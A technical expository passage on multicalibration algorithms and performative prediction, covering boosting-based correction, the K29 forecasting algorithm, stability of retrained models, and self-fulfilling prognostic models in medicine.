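In practice, the algorithm has to estimate d from a sample of labels. If the estimate is off by e, the squared distance falls by s(d² − e²). A correction therefore helps as long as the estimate's error is smaller than the error being corrected.

Reusing one sample for thousands of corrections is also a problem, because each correction changes the prediction levels, so the sets the algorithm checks later depend on accidents in the data it has already used. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrow a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to answer questions about a dataset without revealing its individual records. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set. If that is close enough to the sample average, the algorithm receives only confirmation that it is. Otherwise it receives a noisy estimate of the sample average.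 *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that even the best methods can need about 1/ε³ examples to achieve multicalibration to within ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration.

The finished predictor is a list of corrections. To score a new person, a program starts at 1/2 and applies each correction whose group and level match. The limit on the list's length depends on α and the size of the sets, but not on the number of groups in C.

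The algorithm can also start from an existing model's predictions. If the averages it uses are exact, every correction brings those predictions closer to the true probabilities. Allowing for approximation, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor's squared distance from the true probabilities can be within 6α of the smallest achieved by any model in a given set. Several other fairness criteria, by contrast, can force a predictor away from the true probabilities.

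Enforcing multicalibration can increase a model's error when data is limited. In Ye and Li's simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), more groups and finer prediction levels improved calibration but slightly raised the squared error, particularly when they divided the data into many small sets.

### The search as a learning problem

Checking 63 million groups at every level after every correction would be very slow. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by using a learning algorithm to search for the groups that need correction. They label each person at a given prediction level with the prediction's error, y − p(x), and everyone at other levels with zero. If the predictions are wrong for some group at that level, membership in the group correlates with these labels, and finding functions that correlate with labels is an ordinary learning task.

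The learner only has to return some function with a noticeable correlation whenever a group in C has a larger one. That function need not be the worst group, or even a group in C. Theorists call this a weak agnostic learner, "weak" because a small correlation is enough and "agnostic" because it requires no assumptions about where the labels come from.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) states the correction for any such function. Let c be a test with values between −1 and 1 that may depend on both the features and the current prediction, and let

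β = E[c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x))].

Adding β · c to the predictions changes the squared loss by −2β² + β²E[c²]. Since c² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least β². This is a form of boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by repeatedly fitting a simple one to the remaining errors.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the search altogether, because an efficient algorithm for multicalibrating over C could also be used to solve the learning problem for C. One would rescale the labels to run from −1 to 1, train a multicalibrated predictor on them, and take the sign of each prediction. The resulting function correlates with the labels whenever some group in C does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some collections must grow as a power of the number of groups. The developer's choice of C therefore determines how much computation is needed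 as well as which groups are protected.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) describes the same task as a two-player game. A learner chooses a predictor, and an auditor chooses a group, a prediction level and a direction, too high or too low. The score is the predictor's average error in that direction, counting as zero anyone who is outside the group or receives a different prediction. The learner tries to keep the score low. Predicting the true probabilities makes every score zero, so a good strategy for the learner exists. A predictor is multicalibrated with error ε if every possible score is below ε.

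Scores in this game weight each error by the size of the set, so a 50-point error in a set with 1% of the population scores only 0.005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error within each set, which gives small groups more protection but requires each set to have a minimum size.

The players improve over many rounds, and each can use one of two strategies. A best response is the choice that does best against the opponent's latest move. A no-regret strategy adjusts gradually and does nearly as well on average as the best single choice in hindsight. In the correction algorithm, the auditor best-responds by finding a badly predicted set, and the learner uses a no-regret strategy. In online algorithms, which make predictions one at a time while the data may keep changing, the learner best-responds and the auditor uses a no-regret strategy. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this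 swap is the main difference between the two families of algorithms.

Because the strategies are interchangeable, a better one for either player improves the whole algorithm. For a model that chooses among k labels, Haghtalab and colleagues cut the number of searches from about k/ε² to about ln(k)/ε². For a photo tagger with 1,000 tags, the factor that depends on k falls from 1,000 to about 7. Methods of this kind often produce a random mixture of predictors, so the same pupil could get a different risk score on each run. Haghtalab and colleagues' method can also produce a single fixed predictor.

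### When minimising a loss is enough

Correcting a violation of size β can lower the squared loss by β². If a developer minimises the loss over a family of predictors that contains the corrected version of each of its members, the resulting predictor is therefore multicalibrated without further correction. Logistic regression does not meet this condition, because adding a correction to its S-shaped curve usually gives a curve of some other shape.

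Neural networks come much closer. A slightly larger network can contain the original network, a second network that computes the test c, and a few units that add the correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* builds its theorem on this fact. Suppose that the correction adds k units, that allowing k more units lowers the best achievable loss by at most a, and that training came within ε of the best loss for the current size. The correction can then lower the trained network's loss by at most a + ε, so β² ≤ a + ε.

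Predicting 1/2 for everyone has a squared loss of 1/4, so as a network grows by k units at a time, the best loss can drop by 0.01 or more at most 25 times. At any size where adding k units lowers the best loss by less than 0.01, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size has violations of at most √0.01 = 0.1 for all the tests that k units can handle.

The theorem applies to networks that minimise the expected loss, and no one can guarantee that training on a finite sample will find one. The theorem also does not identify the 25 exceptional sizes. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), Globus-Harris and Livni Navon make the related objection that a developer cannot tell from the theorem which tests a given network will pass.

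A developer can check this by fitting a correction and measuring whether it lowers the loss on new data. For ordinary calibration, Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version of their relabelling result. A smoothed measure of calibration error is small if and only if no smooth relabelling lowers the loss by much. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) shows that ordinary training with a penalty on large weights can also keep the smoothed calibration error small.

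So correction is worth trying when the model comes from a restricted family, when training stopped well short of the lowest loss, or when the tests are more complex than the model can represent. Otherwise it may waste data, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite benchmarks on which correction did worse than simpler recalibration.

Losses also determine which statistics a developer can multicalibrate. Noarov and Roth prove in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) that, under mild conditions, a continuous statistic can be multicalibrated only if some loss is smallest on average when the prediction equals the statistic's true value. Squared loss has this property for the mean, but no loss has it for the variance. Suppose that people with one set of features always earn $20,000 and people with another always earn $40,000. A perfect predictor of variance outputs zero for everyone,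 because features determine income. But incomes vary across the people who get that prediction, so the perfect predictor is not calibrated.

### Convergence of gradient-boosted versions

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Recent multicalibration methods run it repeatedly and give the trees the current prediction as an extra feature. A tree can then split, for example, on age and on whether the prediction is above 0.6. This finds the group and the prediction level together, so the developer does not have to list the groups. One such method, MCGrad, was in use at large scale before anyone had proved that it converges. The usual convergence proofs do not cover it because the features change whenever the predictions do.

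*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the changes in predictions between rounds shrink toward zero. Over T rounds, the smallest change is at most a constant divided by √T, plus a term for imperfect fitting. The multicalibration error on the training data has a bound of the same form, so halving this bound takes about four times as many rounds. For squared loss, the changes shrink by a constant factor each round if the trees respond smoothly to the current prediction. Ordinary trees do not, since their output jumps at each split, but on five datasets the changes still shrank at a roughly constant rate for most of the 20 rounds.

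The guarantee for new data is much weaker. With n examples and p weak learners (the simple predictors that boosting combines), the bound on the error is proportional to (p/n)^(1/6). For 100 learners and 100 million examples this is 0.1 before constants, and halving it would take 64 times as much data. In the experiments, the error on held-out data fell at first and then rose on some datasets, by up to a third on the smaller ones. With standard updates, the best round was the first or second on datasets of at most 2,000 examples, and about the sixth on those with more than 20,000. The training error keeps falling after that, so a developer has to use held-out data to choose the number of rounds.

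Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse a version that accepts a new round only if it lowers the squared loss by some minimum amount. The loss starts at 1 or less, so with a minimum of 0.001 there can be at most 1,000 rounds. They find that the guarantee depends on which corrections the trees can express. If the trees can add any multiple of a test to the predictions, the result is multiaccurate for that test. To get multicalibration, the trees must also be able to limit the correction to people whose current prediction lies in a chosen interval, and the developer must round the final predictions to a fixed set of levels. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that this rounding is necessary in general. Without it, predictions can differ by tiny amounts from person to person, and checking each level then means checking individual people.

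Ye and Li cover a broader class of boosting methods and losses. They show that the predictions converge to the best ones the method can reach by adding corrections to its starting point. After B corrections, the excess loss has fallen at least as fast as 1/B, and for squared loss each correction reduces it by at least a constant factor. They also prove that the usual stopping rule certifies multicalibration. If the search finds no violation above α, then every reachable test of standard size has a violation of at most 2α/κ, where κ is the fraction of the largest violation the search is sure to find. If the search might find only a tenth of the largest violation, the guarantee weakens to 20α. The theorem takes κ as given, so a developer with a poor search may overestimate how well calibrated the model is.

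### From multiaccuracy to consistent calibration

Multiaccuracy and consistent calibration are closely linked when labels are binary. The derivation here uses only the two definitions. A bias metric φ takes two possible values for each input, φ(x, 1) and φ(x, 0). Let Δ(x) be the difference φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0). Then

φ(x, y) = φ(x, 0) + y · Δ(x).

If the model samples its output ŷ, it outputs 1 with probability p(x), so the average of φ(x, ŷ) for that input is φ(x, 0) + p(x) · Δ(x). Subtracting this and averaging over inputs gives

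E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ)] = E[(y − p(x)) · Δ(x)].

The left side is the quantity that consistent calibration limits, and the right side is the multiaccuracy error for the test Δ. Because the two sides are equal, sampling from a predictor preserves the average of φ to within δ if and only if the predictor is multiaccurate for Δ with error at most δ.

For the overall share of photos tagged "nurse", Δ is 1 for every photo, so the average predicted probability only has to match the nurse share. For the share of photos that both show a woman and are tagged "nurse", Δ is 1 for photos of women and 0 for the rest. A metric that counts stereotyped tags, "nurse" for women and "doctor" for men, has a Δ of 1 for women and −1 for men. Multiaccuracy within both groups covers all three metrics. With more than two possible tags, the same argument gives one term for each tag, and each tag's predicted probability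 has to pass its own test.

Consistent calibration also requires this for every possible labelling of the data. The correction algorithm can meet that requirement because its proof holds whatever the true probabilities are, but the developer has to run it again at every retraining. If it achieves an error of α with probability 1 − ξ, then δ is at most α + ξ for a metric between 0 and 1, because the error is at most 1 when the algorithm fails. For example, an error of 0.9 percentage points and a failure probability of 0.1% give a δ of at most 1 percentage point. Taori and Hashimoto's theorem then limits the average drift.

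Full multicalibration is unnecessary for this purpose. A developer who knows which statistic to protect needs only one test and no search. A larger collection of tests helps when the developer does not know which statistic will matter, because multiaccuracy on many groups protects every metric whose Δ is a weighted sum of those groups. Checking each prediction level separately matters when people act on the probabilities themselves.

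Dwork, Kim and colleagues proved the underlying equivalence in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). In their setup, a test receives a person's features and a label that is either real or sampled from the predictor. The predictor succeeds if every test in a given collection accepts real and sampled labels at nearly the same rate. Each test defines two groups, the people it accepts when the label is 1 and those it accepts when the label is 0. Multiaccuracy on those groups makes the real and sampled labels indistinguishable. If the tests also receive the predicted probability, the corresponding condition is multicalibration.

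A bias metric is a test of the first kind, though it may return a number instead of accepting or rejecting. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) states the condition for tests with values between −1 and 1, which covers such metrics. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves a matching result for losses. If φ is the loss of a fixed decision rule, its average is the same under real and sampled labels exactly when the predictor is multiaccurate for the corresponding Δ. If the tests also include the losses of people who base their decisions on p(x), the predictor must also be calibrated.

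Multicalibration no longer ensures that a model's outputs match the label rate in each group when the model uses argmax prediction, because the outputs don't follow p(x). In the four-cell population, the final predictions equal the true rates, so they are multicalibrated for any collection of groups. Sampling from them assigns label 1 to 70% of women and 30% of men, as in the data. Argmax assigns label 1 to all women and no men, although the overall share of 1s stays at 50%.

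The formula still applies to argmax, or any other output rule, if p(x) is replaced by the probability r(x) that the rule outputs 1. Sharpening the probabilities before sampling causes a milder distortion. For example, if each photo has a two-thirds chance of being tagged "nurse", squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the nurse share from 67% to 80%. A rule with no randomness can pass if its errors cancel within the groups that matter, for instance by tagging two of every three similar photos "nurse". The conjecture of distributional generalization implies roughly this behavior for classifiers that fit their training data exactly.

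## Theorems on predictions that change the outcome

Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift assumes that people label the same way in every round. This assumption fails when people act on predictions, because each new model then changes the outcomes the next model learns from. A safeguard for this kind of loop must ensure that predictions are still correct after people react to them.

### Whether a published forecast can be right

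Morgenstern, who doubted in 1928 that a published forecast could be right, compared the problem to a chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on the train, and so on without end.

A forecast that affects the outcome can still be right if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in how people react. Let g(p) be the probability of an event when the forecaster announces p. The forecast is right if g(p) = p. The difference g(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so if g is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p. Herbert Simon and, independently, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954, *The Predictability of Social Events*) made this argument with Brouwer's fixed-point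 theorem, which extends it to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found an exception in a model of markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

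Even when a correct forecast exists, the proof gives no way to find it without knowing g. The proof also fails if reactions to the forecast change abruptly, for instance because a school helps every pupil above a cutoff and nobody below it.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem its modern form in *Performative Prediction*. A distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that results from deploying it. Developers do not know the map, and can only deploy a model and collect the cases that follow. The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

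The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model brings about, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

The two properties differ even in a simple case. Suppose again that a school scales its help to the predicted risk, so that predicting θ for every pupil leads to a dropout rate of 0.5 − 0.5θ. With squared loss, the performative risk is 0.5 − 1.5θ + 2θ².

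| Prediction for every pupil | Dropout rate that follows | Squared loss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 33.3% | 0.222 | Stable |
| 0.375 | 31.3% | 0.219 | Optimal |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | Fewest dropouts |

The optimal prediction is about 6 points too high, but it has a slightly lower loss than the calibrated one because it prompts the school to help more, which makes dropping out rarer and easier to predict. Neither optimality nor calibration measures what the school cares about. A prediction of 1 leads to the most help and no dropouts, but it has the highest possible loss.

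When predictions fulfil themselves, the optimal model exaggerates differences between people. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can represent two equal groups of borrowers. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default if the bank predicted 50% for everyone, and each 10 points added to a group's prediction raises its default rate by 2 points. Predictions of 75% and 25% are then stable. Predictions of about 83% and 17% are optimal, although about 77% and 23% of the groups would then default.

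### When retraining converges

Retraining reaches a stable model if predictions influence the data weakly enough. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues combines three numbers:

- The sensitivity L limits the influence of the model. Changing the model by a distance d shifts the data by at most Ld in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
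- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward.

If ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

This follows from comparing two deployed models that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most Ld, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βLd. Because the losses curve upward at a rate of at least γ, their lowest points are at most βLd/γ apart. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most ρ. If one of them is the stable model, retraining leaves it in place and moves the other towards it.

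For a single predicted probability and squared loss, β and γ are equal, so ρ is the maximum rate at which the outcome changes with the prediction. In the school example, ρ is 0.5, and each retraining halves the prediction's distance from one third. If the dropout rate were 1 − θ instead, ρ would be 1. Predictions starting at 0.2 would then alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 and never reach the stable value of one half.

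Weak influence does not guarantee that retraining converges if the loss is not strongly convex. In one counterexample, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = Lθ and the loss is yθ. A positive θ leads to positive outcomes, for which −1 has the lowest loss. But −1 leads to negative outcomes, for which 1 has the lowest loss. Retraining therefore keeps switching between −1 and 1, however small L is.

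This gap matters in practice because neither log loss nor squared loss is strongly convex on a single case when a linear model uses several features. A developer can raise γ by penalising large weights, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty large enough to guarantee convergence may also eliminate the meaningful solutions.

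Weak influence also keeps stable and optimal models close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2KL/γ, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For a single probability and squared loss, the bound is 2L, which is uninformative once L reaches one half because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

### The alternating example

In the example of the school that helped either everybody or nobody, no prediction was stable, and retraining alternated between 0 and 1 forever. In a version of that example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

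A random mixture of two predictions comes very close to stability. Suppose the developer gives each person a prediction of 0.50 or 0.51 with equal probability. Those given 0.50 have outcome 1, for a squared loss of 0.25, and those given 0.51 have outcome 0, for a loss of about 0.26, so the average loss is 0.255. Half of the outcomes are 1s, so the best single prediction for the same data is 0.50, with a loss of 0.25. Switching to it would reduce the loss by only 0.005, and the developer can make this reduction as small as they like by bringing the two predictions closer together.

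In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that a developer can arrive at such a mixture by keeping old data. If each new prediction is the average of all outcomes so far, a run that starts at 1 continues with 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7. Half of the later predictions equal 1/2 and the rest are slightly above it. A random draw from a long run is therefore nearly stable, and in this example it is also nearly optimal, since no prediction has a performative risk below 0.25.

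The mixture is stable, but neither of its two values is stable on its own. If the developer predicted 0.51 for everyone for a year, all outcomes would be 0, and retraining on that year's data would move the prediction to 0. The comparison also excludes rival predictors that use the number each person received. That number determines the outcome, so the mixture is badly miscalibrated at both values.

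### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

Online calibration is a way to find such mixtures without knowing how people react. A forecaster announces a probability each day, sees the outcome, and tries to be calibrated over the whole sequence, whatever the outcomes are. No deterministic method can always succeed, because an adversary who knows the method can make it rain whenever the forecast is 1/2 or less and keep the day dry otherwise, as in the alternating example. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2.

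Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated even if an adversary chooses the weather. The adversary may know the probability of each possible forecast but must choose the weather before the forecaster draws one. Suppose forecasts of a 50% chance of rain have so far been too low and forecasts of 51% too high. The forecaster can choose between them at random, with odds set so that the expected new error hardly adds to the accumulated errors, whether or not it rains.

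That order of events does not hold in a school or a bank, where people react to the forecast they receive. In the alternating example, the outcome is always 1 after a forecast of 50% and always 0 after a forecast of 51%, no matter how the forecaster chooses between them. No method can be calibrated at each value, so the guarantee has to be weaker.

Perdomo states it in terms of tests. A test c(x, p) is a function of a person's features and the forecast they received. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated with error ε over a collection C of tests if

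|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

where y is the outcome that follows the forecast p. Multicalibration has the same form, but its outcomes do not depend on the predictor.

### The K29 algorithm

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced an algorithm called K29 in 2005 that meets this kind of guarantee even if an adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. K29 uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. For a finite collection of tests with values between −1 and 1, the kernel k((x, p), (x′, p′)) can be the sum of c(x, p) · c(x′, p′) over all the tests. When a person with features x arrives, K29 computes a weighted sum of past errors for each possible forecast p:

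S(p) = Σᵢ k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) · (yᵢ − pᵢ).

If S(p) is positive, forecasts in cases similar to (x, p) have been too low. K29 forecasts 1 if S(1) is at least zero, and 0 if S(0) is at most zero. Otherwise S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative, and K29 uses binary search to find a forecast p where S(p) = 0.

The proof keeps a running total of c(xᵢ, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) for each test. Let V be the sum of the squares of these totals. A new forecast p with outcome y changes V by

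2(y − p) · S(p) + (y − p)² · Σ c(x, p)².

The first term is never positive. It is zero if S(p) = 0. If K29 forecasts 1, then S(1) ≥ 0 and y − 1 ≤ 0, and both signs are reversed if it forecasts 0. The second term is at most |C|, the number of tests, so V is at most T|C| after T rounds. Therefore no total exceeds √(T|C|), and the average error on each test is at most √(|C|/T).

How well K29 forecasts depends on the tests. With only the constant test c = 1, K29 forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 in the alternating example, as naive retraining does. The average forecast and the average outcome both equal one half, which is all the 1954 proofs guaranteed, but each forecast is as wrong as possible. Adding the test c = p − 1/2 changes the sequence to 1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.17, 0.69, 0.31, 0.66. The forecasts continue to alternate above and below one half, and after 10,000 rounds they are within about half a percentage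 point of it.

K29 needs tests that are continuous in the forecast, because otherwise S may jump from positive to negative without equaling zero. In the alternating example, no predictor can pass both of the following discontinuous tests. One equals 1 for forecasts up to 1/2 and 0 above, and the other does the opposite. Forecasts up to 1/2 are always at least 1/2 too low, and the others are always more than 1/2 too high. At least half of any predictor's forecasts fall in one of these two groups, so its error on one of the tests is at least 0.25. The mixture of 0.50 and 0.51 fails both. A continuous test has almost the same value at 0.50 and 0.51, so the two errors nearly cancel.

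### From a sequence of forecasts to one predictor

Perdomo turns an online algorithm into a predictor that a developer can keep using. The algorithm runs for n rounds, and in each round a new person arrives, receives a forecast and reacts to it. This produces n forecasting rules, one for each round. The final predictor picks one at random for each new person.

With K29 and a finite collection of continuous tests, the error of this predictor on every test is at most

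√(|C|/n) + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/ξ))/n),

except with probability ξ. The first term is K29's average error during the n rounds. The second allows for the chance that the people in those rounds were unusual. With 100 tests, a million people and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 0.022.

The proof makes no assumption about how forecasts influence outcomes, so it covers schools with sharp cutoffs. It works because each rule's errors are measured on people who reacted to that rule's own forecasts. Averaging these errors over the rules gives the error of the random mixture.

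The theorem still assumes that forecasts can change the outcomes but not the features, that people keep reacting in the same way, and that the algorithm sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast. The last assumption is unrealistic for graduation, which happens years after the forecast. K29 also compares each new case with all earlier ones, so the computing time grows with the square of n.

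### Why these predictors are stable

For yes-or-no outcomes, performative multicalibration with a few tests is enough for stability. Let y be the real outcome that follows a forecast p, and let ỹ be a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability p. Let h be any rival predictor in a chosen class, and let ℓ be half the squared loss. Perdomo's proof is a chain of three inequalities:

1. E[ℓ(p, y)] ≤ E[ℓ(p, ỹ)] + ε
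2. E[ℓ(p, ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), ỹ)]
3. E[ℓ(h(x), ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Step 2 holds because squared loss is proper and p is the true probability of the simulated outcome. Step 1 replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, and step 3 reverses the swap. As with a bias metric, the error of each swap equals the error on one test. For step 1, that test is p − 1/2, the difference between ℓ(p, 0) and ℓ(p, 1). For step 3, it is h(x) − 1/2. If the predictor passes both tests to within ε, its loss on the data it brings about is at most 2ε above that of h on the same data. It is therefore stable to within 2ε against every rival h whose test it passes.

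The required tests are continuous in the forecast, so K29 can handle them. They also explain the two runs of the alternating example. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, which is far from stable, passes the constant test but has an error of 1/2 on the test p − 1/2.

### Any no-regret algorithm will do

Farina and Perdomo show that stability can be achieved with a no-regret algorithm as well as through calibration, as long as the algorithm's regret guarantee holds even when each round's data depend on the model just deployed. The algorithm's average regret after T rounds is its average loss per round minus that of the best single model on the same data. They prove that a uniform random mixture of the T deployed models is then stable to within the average regret, in expectation over the data.

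In the proof, the mixture's expected loss is the average of the deployed models' losses, each measured on the distribution that model brought about. A rival's expected loss on the mixture's data is the average of its losses on the same T distributions. The difference equals the expected average regret against that rival, because each round's data are sampled from that round's distribution.

Unlike Perdomo's theorem, this one allows predictions to change features as well as outcomes, and it covers any bounded loss for which a no-regret algorithm exists. Retraining on all past data is such an algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. For a single probability and squared loss, its bound on instability after T rounds is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Gradient descent has a bound proportional to 1/√T for any convex loss with bounded slopes. The online Newton step, a second-order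 method, has a bound proportional to d · ln(T)/T for log loss and squared loss, where d is the number of parameters.

The theorem extends to several developers who influence the same people, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier convergence results required the squares of the developers' ρ values to add up to less than 1, which fails for four developers with a ρ of one half each. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of their joint choices is stable without any such condition.

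The theorem also avoids a hardness result for single models. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but the hardest of them, such as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, probably have no efficient general method for finding it. For a stability error of 0.001, the hardness begins at a ρ no higher than about 1.07, even with squared loss and outcomes that depend linearly on the model.

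Anagnostides and colleagues encode an arbitrary fixed-point problem as a retraining problem. With squared loss and a model x that leads to the outcome g(x), retraining replaces x with g(x), so a stable model is a fixed point of g. If T is any function whose fixed points are hard to find, then g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x) has the same fixed points, but its sensitivity approaches 1 as λ shrinks. A gap of ε between x and g(x) means a gap of ε/λ between x and T(x), so the problem remains hard only if the allowed error shrinks with λ. They also prove that any method that learns about the problem only through retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

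Mixtures are easier to find for the same reason that coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by switching to one fixed move, are easier to find than Nash equilibria. Players who use no-regret strategies reach a coarse correlated equilibrium but may never reach a Nash equilibrium.

Stability does not limit drift, either. If a photo tagger supplies all the labels in its next dataset, a tagger that labels everyone a nurse has zero loss on the data it produces. This tagger is stable and passes every test of performative multicalibration. When a model's outputs return as training labels, people therefore still need to supply some of the labels, as in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem.

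### Stable predictions that explain nothing

A predictor can pass every continuous test and still be nearly as bad as possible. Perdomo constructs an example in a setting without features. A forecast of p makes the event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 otherwise. The predictor chooses with equal probability between 1/2 and a value just above it. Its errors at the two values are 0.01 in opposite directions, so they cancel on every continuous test as the higher value approaches 1/2.

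This predictor has a squared loss of about 0.25. The worst single forecast, 0.49, has a loss of 0.2501. Forecasts of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01, because they make the outcome almost certain. The outcome here is roughly a coin flip because the forecaster predicted one, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

The example is artificial, since few events follow forecasts so closely, but it rules out any general theorem that calibrated predictions are accurate compared with what other predictions would have achieved. Accuracy is also a poor goal here. Squared loss gives forecasts of 0 and 1 the same score, so if the event were graduation, a forecaster who minimised the loss would have no reason to prefer everybody graduating to nobody graduating.

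### Stable predictions that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a more realistic version of the objection. It describes a hospital that wants to reduce the side effects of radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital has treated everyone so far, but now trains a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, but their tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

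The table adds made-up numbers for two groups of equal size. The hospital treats patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Survival before, with everyone treated | Model's prediction | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals often judge models by discrimination, the ability to rank patients. A common measure is the probability that a random survivor had a higher score than a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. In this example, the measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the model has widened the gap between the groups. A hospital that looked only at this number would conclude the model had improved. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the measure by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

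A calibration check does reveal the change, since patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive at a rate of 20%. But the model would also fail the check if it had led to better care. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a setting where the historical policy treats everyone or no one, and the new policy divides patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature. They prove that in this setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed either group's outcome rate. The two groups must have different predictions, or the policy could not treat them differently. Each group's outcome rate must then equal its prediction both before and after deployment, so the rate stays the same. Either the treatment did not change or the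 change had no effect.

With more features, a model could help some patients and harm others who have the same score, yet stay calibrated because the changes in their outcomes might cancel. Multicalibration over the affected groups would rule that out, and the theorem's conclusion would hold again. So a developer who hopes to improve outcomes should not want a model to remain calibrated on the groups it is meant to help.

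Performative multicalibration requires calibration only after deployment, so this theorem doesn't apply to it, but it doesn't prevent the harm. Suppose the hospital retrains on the new data. The next model predicts 60% and 20%, the same patients go without treatment, and the predictions come true. The model is now stable and calibrated for both groups on the outcomes it brings about. Miscalibration was the only sign that something was wrong, and retraining has removed it, while patients with fast-growing tumours continue to die for lack of treatment.

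*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival and doctors stop offering them the machine, even fewer of them may survive. Doctors would then miss later improvements in the technology, since none of these patients would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that learning can stop even when the prediction does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have saved the patient.

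*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback loop, but it leaves less data, and patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome may differ from those they didn't treat. It also requires a record of which predictions influenced which decisions.

### Predicting the outcome of each decision

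Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, address this problem by having the model predict the outcome of each available decision, instead of the outcome that will follow from whatever people decide. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict 40% survival with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. A hospital that could not treat everyone could then save more lives by treating the patients with fast-growing tumours.

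The goal comes from a decision-maker, who supplies a loss and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the model. The loss can reward accurate forecasts, or it can be 1 − y, in which case minimizing it steers people towards the outcome y = 1 regardless of accuracy. Kim and Perdomo call the model a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a chosen collection, these decisions do nearly as well as the best decision rule in a chosen class.

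The proof of optimality has the same three steps as the proof of stability, with one change. In the stability proof, the rival h has to predict outcomes that followed from the deployed predictor's forecasts. Kim and Perdomo instead simulate the outcomes that would follow from the rival's own decisions. If the model's simulated losses match the real ones for both its own decisions and the rival's, its decisions do at least as well as the rival's in the real world, up to a small error.

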